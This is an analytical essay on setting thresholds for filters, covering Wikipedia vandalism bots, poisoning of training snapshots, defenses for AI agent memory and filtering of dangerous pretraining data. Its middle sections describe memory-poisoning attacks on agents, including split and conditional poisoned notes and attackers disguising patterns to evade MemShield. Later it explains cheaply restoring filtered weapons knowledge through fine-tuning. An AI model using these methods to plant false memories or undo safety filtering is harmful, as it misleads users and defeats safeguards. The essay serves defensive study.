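ClueBot NG learns from edits that people have labeled as vandalism or constructive. It scores each new edit and, if the score is above the threshold, reverts it by restoring the previous version. Its operators choose the threshold by limiting the share of good edits that the bot wrongly reverts. According to the bot's documentation, it catches about 40% of vandalism with a limit of 0.1%, and about 55% with the earlier limit of 0.25%.

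Suppose 5% of 10,000 edits are vandalism, which is close to the share of damaged versions in the 2007 study.

| Limit on false positives | Good edits reverted | Vandalism reverted | Vandalism left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 24 | 275 | 225 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 300 |

The stricter limit saves about 14 good edits but leaves 75 more acts of vandalism in place. It is worthwhile if wrongly reverting a good edit does more than about five times as much harm as missing an act of vandalism.

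That can easily be true, because a good edit may stay on the page for years. An average article in 2007 had about 60 views a day, so a good edit would get 21,900 views in a year. If each view is worth 1 and nobody restores the edit, K is 21,900. If a view of vandalism does 20 units of harm and a missed edit gets the average 90 views, M is 1,800. The threshold is then 92%. The edits that the bot would revert under only one of the two limits are about 84% likely to be vandalism, so it should leave them alone.

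The result depends on how long each error lasts. If the author restores the good edit after a day, K is only 60 and the threshold falls to 3%. If the bot's misses get more than about 210 views each, the looser limit is better even when nobody restores the good edit. The average of 90 views includes vandalism that people or earlier bots removed within seconds, so the misses may well get more than that.

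New editors are the least likely to contest a revert, since they may not know how. As Wikipedia tightened its quality control after 2004, a shrinking share of well-meaning newcomers kept editing, and researchers attribute part of the decline to harsher rules and automated tools. When newcomers leave, Wikipedia also loses the edits they would have made later, which raises K further.

Other editors also limit the harm from vandalism that a detector misses. A study by a Wikipedia editor in The Signpost (2009), the site's community newspaper, found a median repair time of four minutes. Volunteers watching the list of recent changes removed most blatant vandalism within seconds, while readers and other editors found the rest more slowly.

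In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) studied four periods in 2011 when ClueBot NG was out of service for days or weeks. Bad edits took almost twice as long to revert, but people eventually reverted them. The bot therefore mainly shortened the time that vandalism stayed up.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, has published newer figures for a different model, which predicts whether editors will revert an edit. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* sets thresholds for lists of suspicious edits for human moderators to check. The limit on false positives is 15%, which is 150 times ClueBot NG's limit, because a wrong flag only takes up a moderator's time. On German Wikipedia, over about 13 months, that threshold would have flagged 108,265 of the 135,169 edits that editors later reverted, or 80%. It would also have flagged 486,875 edits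 that nobody reverted, so fewer than one flag in five would have been correct.

The same limit on false positives gives very different results elsewhere. Detection catches 97% of later-reverted edits on Lithuanian Wikipedia but only 30% on Malay Wikipedia. The limit does not restrict the number of misses, so Malay Wikipedia relies far more on people to notice bad edits.

Wikimedia also has a newer tool, Automoderator, that reverts edits automatically. Wikimedia Phabricator gives an estimated false-positive rate of about 1% at one threshold under test. This rate isn't directly comparable to ClueBot NG's limit of 0.1% of good edits, because the proposed check counts how many of a bot's reverts other users undo. In the example above, ClueBot NG's 10 wrong reverts are 0.1% of good edits but nearly 5% of all its reverts.

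### Errors that readers don't recognize

Fast repair works when a reader can see that something is wrong. Priedhorsky and colleagues sorted 308 incidents by type and found nonsense in 53%, offensive text in 28% and misinformation in 20%. Any reader can spot a page of random letters, but misinformation is harder to spot because people usually look up subjects they don't know well. The study counted only damage that someone later reverted, so it missed false statements that nobody had found.

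On May 26, 2005, an unregistered user posted a false biography of John Seigenthaler, a retired American journalist. It connected him with the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The Signpost's *Retired journalist complains about false biography* (2005) reports that someone corrected a spelling mistake three days later but left the accusation. Nobody replaced the text until September 23, 120 days after it was posted.

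Few other articles linked to Seigenthaler's page, and Wikipedia no longer had records of its views. If the page had one view a day, the hoax got 120 views, not many more than the average incident in the 2007 study. A count of damaged views would then leave out most of the harm to Seigenthaler, just as prevalence leaves out most of the harm from posts that mainly hurt one person.

Answers.com and Reference.com, which republished Wikipedia's articles, kept showing the false biography for weeks after Wikipedia corrected it. In *A false Wikipedia 'biography'* (2005), Seigenthaler compared the spread of such claims to feathers from a torn pillow, which nobody can gather again.

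A lower threshold for ClueBot NG might not have helped with a hoax like this, since a plausible sentence can get a low score. Wikipedia instead made such pages harder to create and find. It stopped unregistered users from starting articles on the English site. Search engines also can't list a new article until an editor has reviewed it or 90 days have passed, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, a description of Wikimedia's data service for companies. This reduces reads while the risk is highest, without deleting anything. But if nobody reviewed a hoax for 120 days, search engines could still list it for the last 30.

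### Copies that keep a brief error

Developers who train language models on Wikipedia usually download a complete copy, or snapshot, which Wikimedia makes twice a month. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that a bad edit that is on the page when it is copied stays in the snapshot permanently, even if someone repairs the live page a minute later.

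Carlini and colleagues measured how long reverted edits had stayed on English Wikipedia between January 2021 and June 2022. People or bots reverted about half within five minutes and 90% within a day, but about 32% lasted more than an hour, and the average was 2.5 hours. An edit made at a random time that lasts 2.5 hours has only about a 0.7% chance of being on the page when Wikimedia copies it, so most ordinary vandalism never enters a snapshot. A deliberate attacker could do much better than chance, and the researchers concluded that such an attack was practical, though they made no edits to test it.

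Suppose a bad edit lasts five minutes on a page with 60 views a day. On average 0.2 people see it, so h × r × T is close to zero. If the edit enters a snapshot, every developer who downloads that snapshot gets the error, and nearly all of the edit's harm is in L, the harm that remains after removal. Wikimedia Enterprise notes that model makers often include Wikipedia several times in their training data, so a model may train on the error repeatedly. How many bad documents it takes to harm a model is a separate question.

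The threshold for skipping an edit before copying should therefore be much lower than the threshold for reverting it. A developer who skips a suspicious edit can use the page's previous version and, if the edit was good, will usually get it in the next snapshot. In the German data, the moderators' threshold would keep out 80% of the edits that people later reverted and delay 15% of the others. Reverting edits automatically at that threshold would have undone nearly half a million that nobody objected to.

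There is some evidence that leaving text out of training data does little harm to a model. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2026) found that language models trained on a quality-filtered Wikipedia largely matched or beat models trained on the unfiltered text. The filters mostly removed text in the wrong language, repeated templates and articles written by bots, so the result applies only indirectly to vandalism.

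Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikimedia wait before releasing a snapshot. It could copy the pages, hold the copy for a day, and add any repairs that trusted editors make in that time. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the share of vandalism that remains from about 50% to 10%, but it would do little against a false statement that takes months to find.

Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before the paper came out, but it doesn't appear to have announced such a delay for its free snapshots. Companies that use its data service, Wikimedia Enterprise, have other protection. Wikimedia Enterprise (2023) describes signals that let a company set its own threshold for vandalism and wait for a page version that meets it. The service later added a score for how likely editors are to revert each version. Companies on its live feed receive repairs automatically, while the service tells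 others to request the corrected page. None of these measures changes a model that a developer has already trained on the old text.

Keeping a fixed copy does protect against later tampering. Many image collections are only lists of web links, so a picture can change after someone has checked it. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six collections published digital fingerprints of the original images, which let a downloader reject any file that has changed. The check has many false positives. In one collection, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched exactly. The other 1.8 million had changed, and many such changes, like resizing, are harmless.

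### Rules for AI-written articles

Errors in AI-written text can last because the writing looks competent. A false claim may come with a citation, and an editor has to open the source to discover that it doesn't support the claim. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), by Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches people to edit Wikipedia, describes verifiability as a central concern.

English Wikipedia's recent rules let editors act before they have found a specific error. Since August 2025, editors have been able to nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. In March 2026 the site banned using language models to generate or rewrite article content, except to copyedit one's own writing or to translate from another language's Wikipedia.

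Both rules fit the cost rule if errors in AI-written articles take a long time to find. Suppose an editor needs two hours to check every citation in an article that a model can write in a minute. Editors then can't check articles as fast as people can post them, so errors accumulate. Deleting an article loses whatever was correct in it, but someone can write that material again from the sources. The rules don't help with a false article that a person wrote, like the one about Seigenthaler.

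Editors still have to recognize AI-written text, and detectors make mistakes. Wiki Education runs its participants' edits through a detector called Pangram and automatically emails the participant when it flags something. Wiki Education treats a flag as a reason to check the text further, not as proof that AI wrote it. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education's review of its experience in 2025, lists bibliographies in participants' draft pages among the false positives. Such mistakes do little harm because a flag only leads to more checking, as in the first stage of a two-stage filter.

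The exception for translation allows old errors to spread. A translated article can carry a false claim into another language, and when an editor later corrects the original, the translation stays wrong until someone notices the error there too.

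## Agent memory checked when notes are saved or when they are used

A note in an AI agent's memory can remain after its source is corrected, as can a claim in a translated Wikipedia article. The survey *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) defines agent memory as information from earlier observations or experience that persists and later affects the agent's reasoning, answers or actions. A false note can therefore do harm in sessions unrelated to the one in which the agent saved it.

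### How a note reaches later sessions

A language model doesn't keep past conversations, so developers give the agent a separate store. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) describes the usual steps. After each message, a model selects what to keep and writes it to the store as short notes. When the user asks a question, the system finds the notes most similar to it (ten in Bhowmik's test) and adds them to the model's input. A false note ranks as high as a true one if it matches the question equally well.

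Bhowmik's agent processed 750 messages, saved about 1,100 notes and retrieved 2,550 notes to answer 255 questions, or about 2.3 reads for every write. This ratio rises as the user asks more questions. In a store that many users share, one false note can reach everyone whose questions match it. Agents also summarize old notes to save space, and a false statement can survive in a summary after someone deletes the original note.

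Memory poisoning is an attack that gets an agent to save false or harmful notes. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent's memory store, because agents save information from web pages, tools and other agents. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that the more readily an agent saves and retrieves notes, the easier it is to exploit.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plain false statements to a standard memory test, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. They made up only 1.2% of the stored text, but the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30% because Karunanidhi wrote them to match the test questions. A filter that checked each note when it was saved had caught 83% of hidden instructions in other tests. It blocked none of the 360 false statements, because a note with the wrong number of playlists reads the same as one with the right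 number.

Changing the threshold would not fix this. If the filter can't distinguish true notes from false ones, every note has the same probability of being false, which is 1.2% here. The threshold then blocks every note if it is below 1.2% and none if it is above. Under the cost rule, blocking every note is right only if a false note does more than about 82 times as much harm as losing a true one.

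### Requiring support before a note becomes a belief

A filter can do better if it has information beyond the note's own text. *Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026) proposes SAGE-Mem, which compares each observation with others. Suppose an agent reads on a web page that a supplier has changed its bank account. SAGE-Mem can keep this as evidence, but promotes it to a belief only if it has enough independent support and nothing contradicts it. SAGE-Mem also checks observations before storing them, and considers a note's origin before letting the agent rely on it.

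Keeping unsupported observations as evidence reduces K, much as archiving rejected notes does. If the supplier has changed its account, a later invoice can provide the missing support.

Pandey tested SAGE-Mem on long conversations with planted false content. The comparison system MMA filters notes only at retrieval.

| System | Attacks that got into memory | Attacks that reached retrieved notes | Harmless tasks completed during attacks |
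|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 100% | 15.8% | 65.5% |
| RSum | 0.4% | 0.8% | 41.0% |
| SAGE-Mem | 0.4% | At most 0.2% | 41.8% |

SAGE-Mem allowed about 16 fewer successful attacks at retrieval per 100 attempts than MMA, but it also completed about 24 fewer tasks per 100. If attempts and tasks are equally frequent, SAGE-Mem is better when a successful attack does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as an unfinished task. If there is only one attempt per 100 tasks and the loss of completed tasks stays the same, the attack must do more than about 150 times as much harm. SAGE-Mem did only slightly better than RSum, so most of its advantage over MMA doesn't depend on its design.

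The results were weaker for agents that browse the web. Against five attacks, a stricter version cut the share that got into memory from 25.5% to 3.7%. However, attacks still succeeded at retrieval 37% of the time, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 19.8% to 9.5%. *Before It Persists* reports much better results for a version designed only to stop attempts to overwrite an answer. It blocked all 388 attempts, and agents using it completed 15.5% of tasks under attack, compared with 16.0% when there was no attack.

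Requiring a second source suits facts that appear in several places. But a user may mention an allergy only once, and a system that waits for one may never treat the allergy as established.

### Checking notes together at retrieval

At retrieval, a system can compare notes before they influence an answer. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) does this to detect coordinated attacks, in which at least two of four retrieved notes are poisoned. Without using the notes' content, it first measures how many pairs were saved close together in time, how often the same writer appears, and how many notes come from the same session or other context.

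In one example, three of the four notes have the same writer and session and were saved within four seconds, so three of the six possible pairs are close in time. The four notes have two writers, which gives a writer overlap of 0.5, and three-quarters of the notes share a session. MemShield combines these values into a score of 0.91, above its threshold of 0.78, and flags the notes without calling a language model.

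If the pattern check finds nothing, a language model estimates the probability that each note is malicious. The group's score is the highest of the four estimates. MemShield sets the threshold for this score by conformal calibration, which limits false positives even if the model's estimates aren't true probabilities.

Suppose a developer scores 30 groups of clean notes and sets the threshold at the highest score. If the next clean group comes from the same kind of traffic, each of the 31 groups is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new group has at most a 1 in 31 chance, or 3.2%, of exceeding the threshold. If the judge gives high scores to everything, the threshold rises too. MemShield uses a looser limit on this chance, 5% plus 1/31, or about 8.2%. With 200 clean groups, that limit would be about 5.5%.

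The limit covers only false positives. For one model, Mistral-7B, many clean notes scored close to 1, so calibration set the threshold at 1 and the judge caught no attacks. On average across 48 combinations of model, search method and dataset, the judge alone caught 38% of attacks, while the pattern check alone and the full system each caught 99%, so the judge added almost nothing to recall.

The full system wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean groups. This can exceed the 8.2% limit because that limit applies only to the judge, and the pattern check has its own threshold, which flags about 5% of clean groups. If 1% of 10,000 retrievals contained a coordinated attack, MemShield would flag 99 of the 100 attacks and about 950 harmless retrievals, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. A wrong flag at retrieval affects only one answer, though, while wrongly blocking a note when it is saved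 prevents every later use of it.

Attackers can also disguise the patterns. When they disguised all three, recall fell to 47%. MemShield does not cover single poisoned notes because there is nothing to compare them with. The patterns would probably be less useful in a personal memory, where most notes have the same writer and many come from one conversation.

### Mistakes that repeat at every retrieval

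A check at retrieval gives the system another chance to catch a bad note, but it can also make the same mistake each time. Bhowmik measured false alarms from both checks on conversations with no attacks, using the same language model for each. The check at saving wrongly blocked 0.4% of messages. The check at retrieval wrongly dropped 2.2% of the notes it judged, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one note.

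The judge at retrieval received only the short note, without the question or the original message, so it had no new information when the same note came up again. It dropped each rejected note 2.4 times on average. A review of a sample of 50 dropped notes found a good reason in the text to drop only two. Three of the 50 drops turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and overall accuracy didn't measurably change.

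If a judge is given only the text of a false note and misses the error once, it will probably miss it again, so checking the note at each of 200 retrievals doesn't amount to 200 independent checks. Bhowmik suggests giving the judge the question and the original message, but hasn't tested this.

### Notes that are harmless when the agent saves them

Some notes are harmful only when combined with others or in certain situations. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built 1,227 test cases in *MemPoison* to compare such notes with ordinary false ones. In 353 cases, a single note is harmful alone. In 253, the attacker splits a false claim across several plausible notes, which mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together. In the other 621, a note has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the agent preparing a monthly report.

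The table gives the share of attacks that led to the attacker's intended answer or action, averaged over ten language models.

| Defense | Where it acts | Single note | Combined notes | Conditional note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check | Saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge | Saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Ranking by source | Retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
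| Consistency, novelty and source checks | Both | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check compares a new note with trusted ones already in the store, looking for overlapping words, different addresses or other identifiers, and wording about replacement. It cut successful single-note attacks by 89%, but combined ones by only 56% and conditional ones by 64%. The language model judge, by contrast, reduced conditional attacks by about as much as single-note attacks. None of the checks that run only when notes are saved brought the success rate of combined or conditional attacks below 19%.

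By contrast, ranking by source, which gives less weight to notes from tools and other agents, hardly helped against single notes but cut combined attacks by two-thirds. The agent retrieved only three notes at a time, so pushing one part of a claim split across notes out of the top three could make the attack fail. When the agent retrieved all the parts, they moved its answer toward the attacker's goal in 84% of cases.

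Gao and colleagues set adjustable thresholds to keep 85% of clean notes in a separate sample. With the consistency check, accuracy without an attack fell from 94.4% to 93.7%, but this is little evidence of how much harm wrong blocks do, because the check let the original clean notes into the store without examining them. In a separate test where the agent needed new information, a filter that blocked every new note kept all the attacks out of memory, but the agent then answered only 2.2% of the questions correctly.

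A threshold applied when notes are saved can't be enough, because the harm depends on facts that don't exist yet. Suppose 1,000 notes mention that a company has opened a second bank account, and ten of them are part of an attack split across several notes. If nothing else distinguishes the ten, the best possible score for every note is 1%, so any threshold will either block all 1,000, including 990 good ones, or let in the ten bad ones. Better calibration can't help, because 1% is already the correct probability.

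A check made when the agent is about to make a payment can use more information, such as the fact that three notes from the same unfamiliar source together direct the money to the new account. If half of such combinations are attacks, the probability of an attack has risen from 1% to 50%, and the check can block or escalate the payment without losing the other notes about second accounts. A later check can also evaluate a conditional note in the situation that activates it.

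A later check won't catch every plain false statement either, because the notes and the question may contain no sign that it is false. The agent then needs an outside source, such as the supplier's official contact details. The check at saving is still useful for notes that are clearly harmful by themselves. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) combines such a check with a second one that compares each retrieved note with the current question and looks for embedded instructions and claims it can't verify.

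### Deleting notes that are still needed

A wrongly deleted note can do harm for as long as a false one. If an agent deletes the note of a patient's allergy, every later answer will be missing that information, and nothing will prompt the agent to ask about it. This loss belongs in K in the cost rule.

*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces this risk by separating outdated notes from deleted ones. When a doctor changes an insulin dose, the system moves the old dose to a history store and links it to the new one, so the agent can answer questions about both current and past treatment. A separate classifier decides which notes in the history the system can delete permanently.

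The researchers had a language model sort 7,073 types of note into 2,849 that were safe to forget, 509 that the system should never forget, and 3,715 that were uncertain. They then used a method related to conformal calibration to choose a deletion threshold that kept the average loss below 1%. The result depended on which deletions counted as losses.

| Deletions counted as losses | Share of the store removed | Share of never-forget notes lost | Share of deleted notes that were safe to forget |
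|---|---|---|---|
| Never-forget notes only | 14.7% | 8.1% | 69.4% |
| Never-forget and uncertain notes | 2.3% | 0.3% | 92.9% |

The first rule met its 1% limit during calibration because it averaged losses over all types of note. Only about 7% of types are never-forget, and deleting notes of any other type counts as harmless, so an average loss of 1% allows a loss of about 14% among never-forget types. The second rule protects about 60% of types, so the same average allows a loss of only about 1.7% among them.

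In a store of about 24,000 notes, including 617 never-forget notes in the history, the looser rule would remove about 3,000 more notes but lose about 48 more never-forget ones. It is better only if losing one never-forget note does less harm than keeping about 60 extra notes. That is hard to defend for medical records, since the main harm of keeping old notes in a history store is the space they take up.

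With the stricter rule, 20 of 496 test answers improved and 14 got worse, which is consistent with no effect. The limit doesn't guarantee medical safety, because a language model supplied the labels and might mark a note as safe to forget when a doctor would not.

### Safety rules lost in summaries

An agent can also lose a note unintentionally during compaction, when it summarizes its working text to save space. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, give the example of a medical agent whose summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. A few messages later, the agent recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

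Claude Code's compaction command was tested on 20 sets of real instructions for agents, with the goal of halving the text each time. The prompt told the model to keep every safety rule word for word, yet only 53% of the rules survived one round and 10% survived five. Other language models lost rules at similar rates.

The system classifies each line before compaction. It keeps safety rules and step-by-step procedures unchanged and shortens everything else, especially accounts of past events. If the rules don't fit in the available space, it reports a failure. This method preserved all the rules when the text was halved once, and 96% of them over five rounds.

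Those figures count only rules that the classifier recognized. Many safety rules look like ordinary facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin." A language model recognized 62% of these when asked to sort lines by type, and 90% when asked how much less safe the agent could become without the line. If compaction keeps 96% of the recognized rules, about 60% of the fact-like rules remain with the first prompt and about 86% with the second.

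The better classifier scores each line from 0 to 1 and protects those above 0.5. The cost rule suggests a lower threshold, because losing a note about an allergy is much worse than keeping an unnecessary sentence. But protecting more lines leaves less room for other notes. It could also make a false rule from an attacker permanent. Zerhoudi and colleagues reduce that risk by giving rules in the system's own settings 2.5 times as much weight as retrieved text.

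### Expiry dates, origins and tracing

An expiry date limits T, the time a false note stays in memory. In the earlier example of a note read 200 times over 20 days, expiry after seven days would cut the harm from 4,000 units to 1,400. But a good note would also be read only 70 times, so the threshold for blocking would stay at about 0.048.

If users can renew good notes, the threshold rises to 0.125, because a wrong block still loses 200 useful reads while a missed false note does only 1,400 units of harm. The filter can let through more doubtful notes because the false ones soon expire. Renewal should require confirmation from the user or a trusted source. If every retrieval renewed a note, an attacker could keep a false one in memory by making it match common questions.

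Expiry could also remove a conditional note before its condition arises, but Gao and colleagues leave gradual forgetting to future work. Simple expiry rules can also delete notes that should be kept. Haghifam and colleagues tried deleting all archived notes, except diagnoses, whose recorded status was neither ongoing nor historical, and lost 264 of the 617 never-forget notes.

Recording each note's origin lets the system treat a user's statement differently from text on a web page. Karunanidhi tested a ranking that adds points for trusted sources. At the original setting, the added points could offset a similarity gap of up to 0.175, but the false notes had gained 0.32 by imitating the questions, so the ranking had no measurable effect. A higher setting raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most notes from untrusted sources were harmless. When the correct answers themselves came from untrusted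 sources, no notes containing them reached the model, and accuracy was 4%.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of retrieved notes from untrusted sources instead of lowering those notes' scores. A limit of three in ten, for example, would leave room for a correct web page without letting false ones fill the list. Nobody has tested this version yet.

The origin also has to stay with the information when the agent rewrites it. If an agent summarizes a web page and the system records the agent as the author, a false claim from the page is trusted as much as the agent. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested a defense that traces how each note was derived, and attacks that passed through a summary or a trusted tool still succeeded 47% of the time. Permanently attaching the original source's authority to the information reduced their success rate to 0% without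 blocking any of the legitimate actions tested.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) uses a similar rule, in which a note can't be trusted more than its source, however convincing its text is. Flooding the memory with repeated false notes always failed against this rule and always succeeded against simpler systems. The defense fails if summaries don't inherit the limit.

Inherited labels can also mark too much content as untrusted. Suppose 5% of notes come from untrusted sources and each summary combines ten notes at random. If one untrusted note marks the whole summary as untrusted, about 40% of summaries will be marked that way, although most of their content comes from trusted sources. Summarizing trusted and untrusted notes separately would avoid much of this.

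Tracing is most useful once someone has found a false note. Gao and colleagues deleted the poisoned notes and the records made from them, then asked the same questions again. More than 90% of the answers that had followed the attacker's version became correct. The researchers already knew which records to delete, but a developer would need a log showing which notes came from which.

In the earlier example, deleting the false note's three copies along with the original would prevent 3,000 units of harm. Deletion wouldn't recall an email or reverse a payment the agent had already sent, but if the system logs which notes the agent used for each action, the developer can find the people affected and warn them.

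## Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data

A developer can trace a false note and delete every copy an agent made of it, but has no similar way to remove what a language model learned in training. A model learns by predicting the next word across billions of documents, and each prediction slightly changes its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. What it learned from one document about biological weapons is mixed with everything else in those weights. Developers therefore try to remove such documents before training starts.

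A document that the filter misses can do harm for as long as anyone uses the model. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model, as difficult and perhaps impossible. Training a new model without the document works but is expensive. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) took about 15,600 hours of processor time to train, and those models are small by current standards. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model or filter its answers, as Anthropic does. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone can keep a copy and run it without filters, so T in the formula for M has no limit.

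Missing a dangerous document and removing a harmless one both affect the model for as long as it is used, so duration doesn't favor a low or a high threshold, as with memory notes. A low threshold is right only if the model loses little when the filter removes a harmless document.

### A word list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed only in what a filter had removed from their training text. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons work. They left out 405 questions because three other models had answered them correctly from the options alone.

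The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data, and the rest go to a small classifier. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more terms, which was 8.42% of the web documents, or about 35 million.

The word list flagged 98% of the labeled test documents on the target subjects, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on those subjects. More than a third of the test documents were on the target subjects, a far higher share than on the web. If 1% of web documents were on those subjects, at most 12% of the documents removed would be.

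The classifier also had a very low threshold, removing a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105. If the scores were calibrated, this would treat a miss as about 94 times as bad as a wrong removal. In practice, O'Brien and colleagues settled on a threshold that removed about 5% of the text in the last stage of training, which contains more science than earlier stages. They write that they "erred on the side of over-filtering". The removed documents include a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a canceled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying.

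The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly. Guessing would give 25% on the dangerous questions. In the harder version of these questions, the model can't compare the options.

| Filter on web text | Filter on last-stage text | Dangerous questions | Dangerous questions, harder version | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
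| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The strictest filter reduced the model to guessing on the harder version and lowered its general knowledge score by 1.7 points. Adding the classifier in the last stage avoided almost all of that loss. Nearly all of the gain in the third row's general average came from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so the gain doesn't mean filtering improved the model. Without that test, the average differs from the unfiltered model's by 0.1 points.

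In the last stage, the classifier cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0% without clearly increasing the model's dangerous knowledge. Many of the word list's wrong removals therefore achieved nothing. Even when wrong removals do little harm, a second stage is worth having if it needs little computing. Running both stages on all the text added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

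EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* describes the researchers' surprise that removing so much text had so little effect. They came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so filtering the training data of a published model protects only as long as the missing knowledge is hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the filtered models for 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the target subjects. They still did worse on the dangerous questions than the unfiltered model.

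Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous subjects. In a comparison with filtering, its protection disappeared after a small amount of further training, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore any of the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

But 10,000 steps takes little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to create. That expense would be less of a barrier if an attacker could use papers that are already public.

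Maiwald's team also trained models on proteins instead of words, leaving out all viral proteins. This made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins but not other proteins, and this selective effect grew with model size. Restoring the lost ability in the largest model, which has 3 billion weights, cost at most about $80 in computing.

Researchers also disagree about why the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resist tampering. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that missing information alone doesn't explain the resistance, because they could eliminate the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models without changing the information either one contained at the start.

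A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models did little better than guessing, but with the right summary in the prompt they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that combined further training with a summary in the prompt.

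This weakness reduces the harm from both kinds of error in the cost rule. As with chat answers, a miss adds less harm if a search tool can find the dangerous text anyway. Wrong removals also become easier to repair, since a biologist can paste a missing paper into the prompt. EleutherAI suggests that companies with private weights could let trusted users' models search a database of sensitive papers. Those users could then retrieve a wrongly removed paper, much as they could restore an archived note. Adding a paper to the prompt helps less when the user needs a broad understanding of a field and doesn't know which papers are missing.

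### A better classifier that made the filter worse

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of several classifiers and thresholds on documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers scored every document and trained new models on those that scored below each threshold. They replaced the removed documents with others, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number.

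At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing. Because that advantage was small, the size of the effect is uncertain. If the published margins of 0.4 points are standard errors, the filter removed between about 22% and 44% of the advantage. None of the tests of harmless abilities showed a significant drop.

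The threshold of 0.939 can't be compared with the 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance* because the scores come from different classifiers, so the higher number doesn't show that the filter is more lenient. If 0.939 were a calibrated probability, it would imply that a wrong removal is 15 times as bad as a miss, but neither team chose its threshold by weighing those errors. Chen and colleagues judged each threshold by training a model and testing what it had learned. This takes far more computing than checking the labels on a sample of documents, but it measures what the developer wants to know.

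The classifiers' scores on labeled test documents turned out to be misleading. Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model they had trained for the task scored 0.94. Claude needed too much computing to read the whole collection, so they used the small model and tried adding Claude as a second step. The small model alone reduced harmful knowledge, but with Claude added the filter did not reduce it, and accuracy on the harmful questions rose slightly.

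Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones in the test, and that written instructions may not capture a subtle definition of harm as well as labeled examples do. Another possible reason is that F1 counts every document equally. Suppose 100 documents are harmful, and ten of them contain most of the knowledge needed to answer the harmful questions. A classifier that misses six of the other 90 has lower recall than one that misses four of those ten, but it leaves less of that knowledge for the model to learn.

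However, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that among their own classifiers, those with higher test scores made better filters.

### Filtering single words

A document about farming can contain one sentence on food poisoning, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or remove the entire document. Rathi and Radford tried removing only the tokens about the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine.

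The classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. It also has to flag whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", not only the medical word. In one version of the filter, the model still reads the flagged tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them, so the model never reads them.

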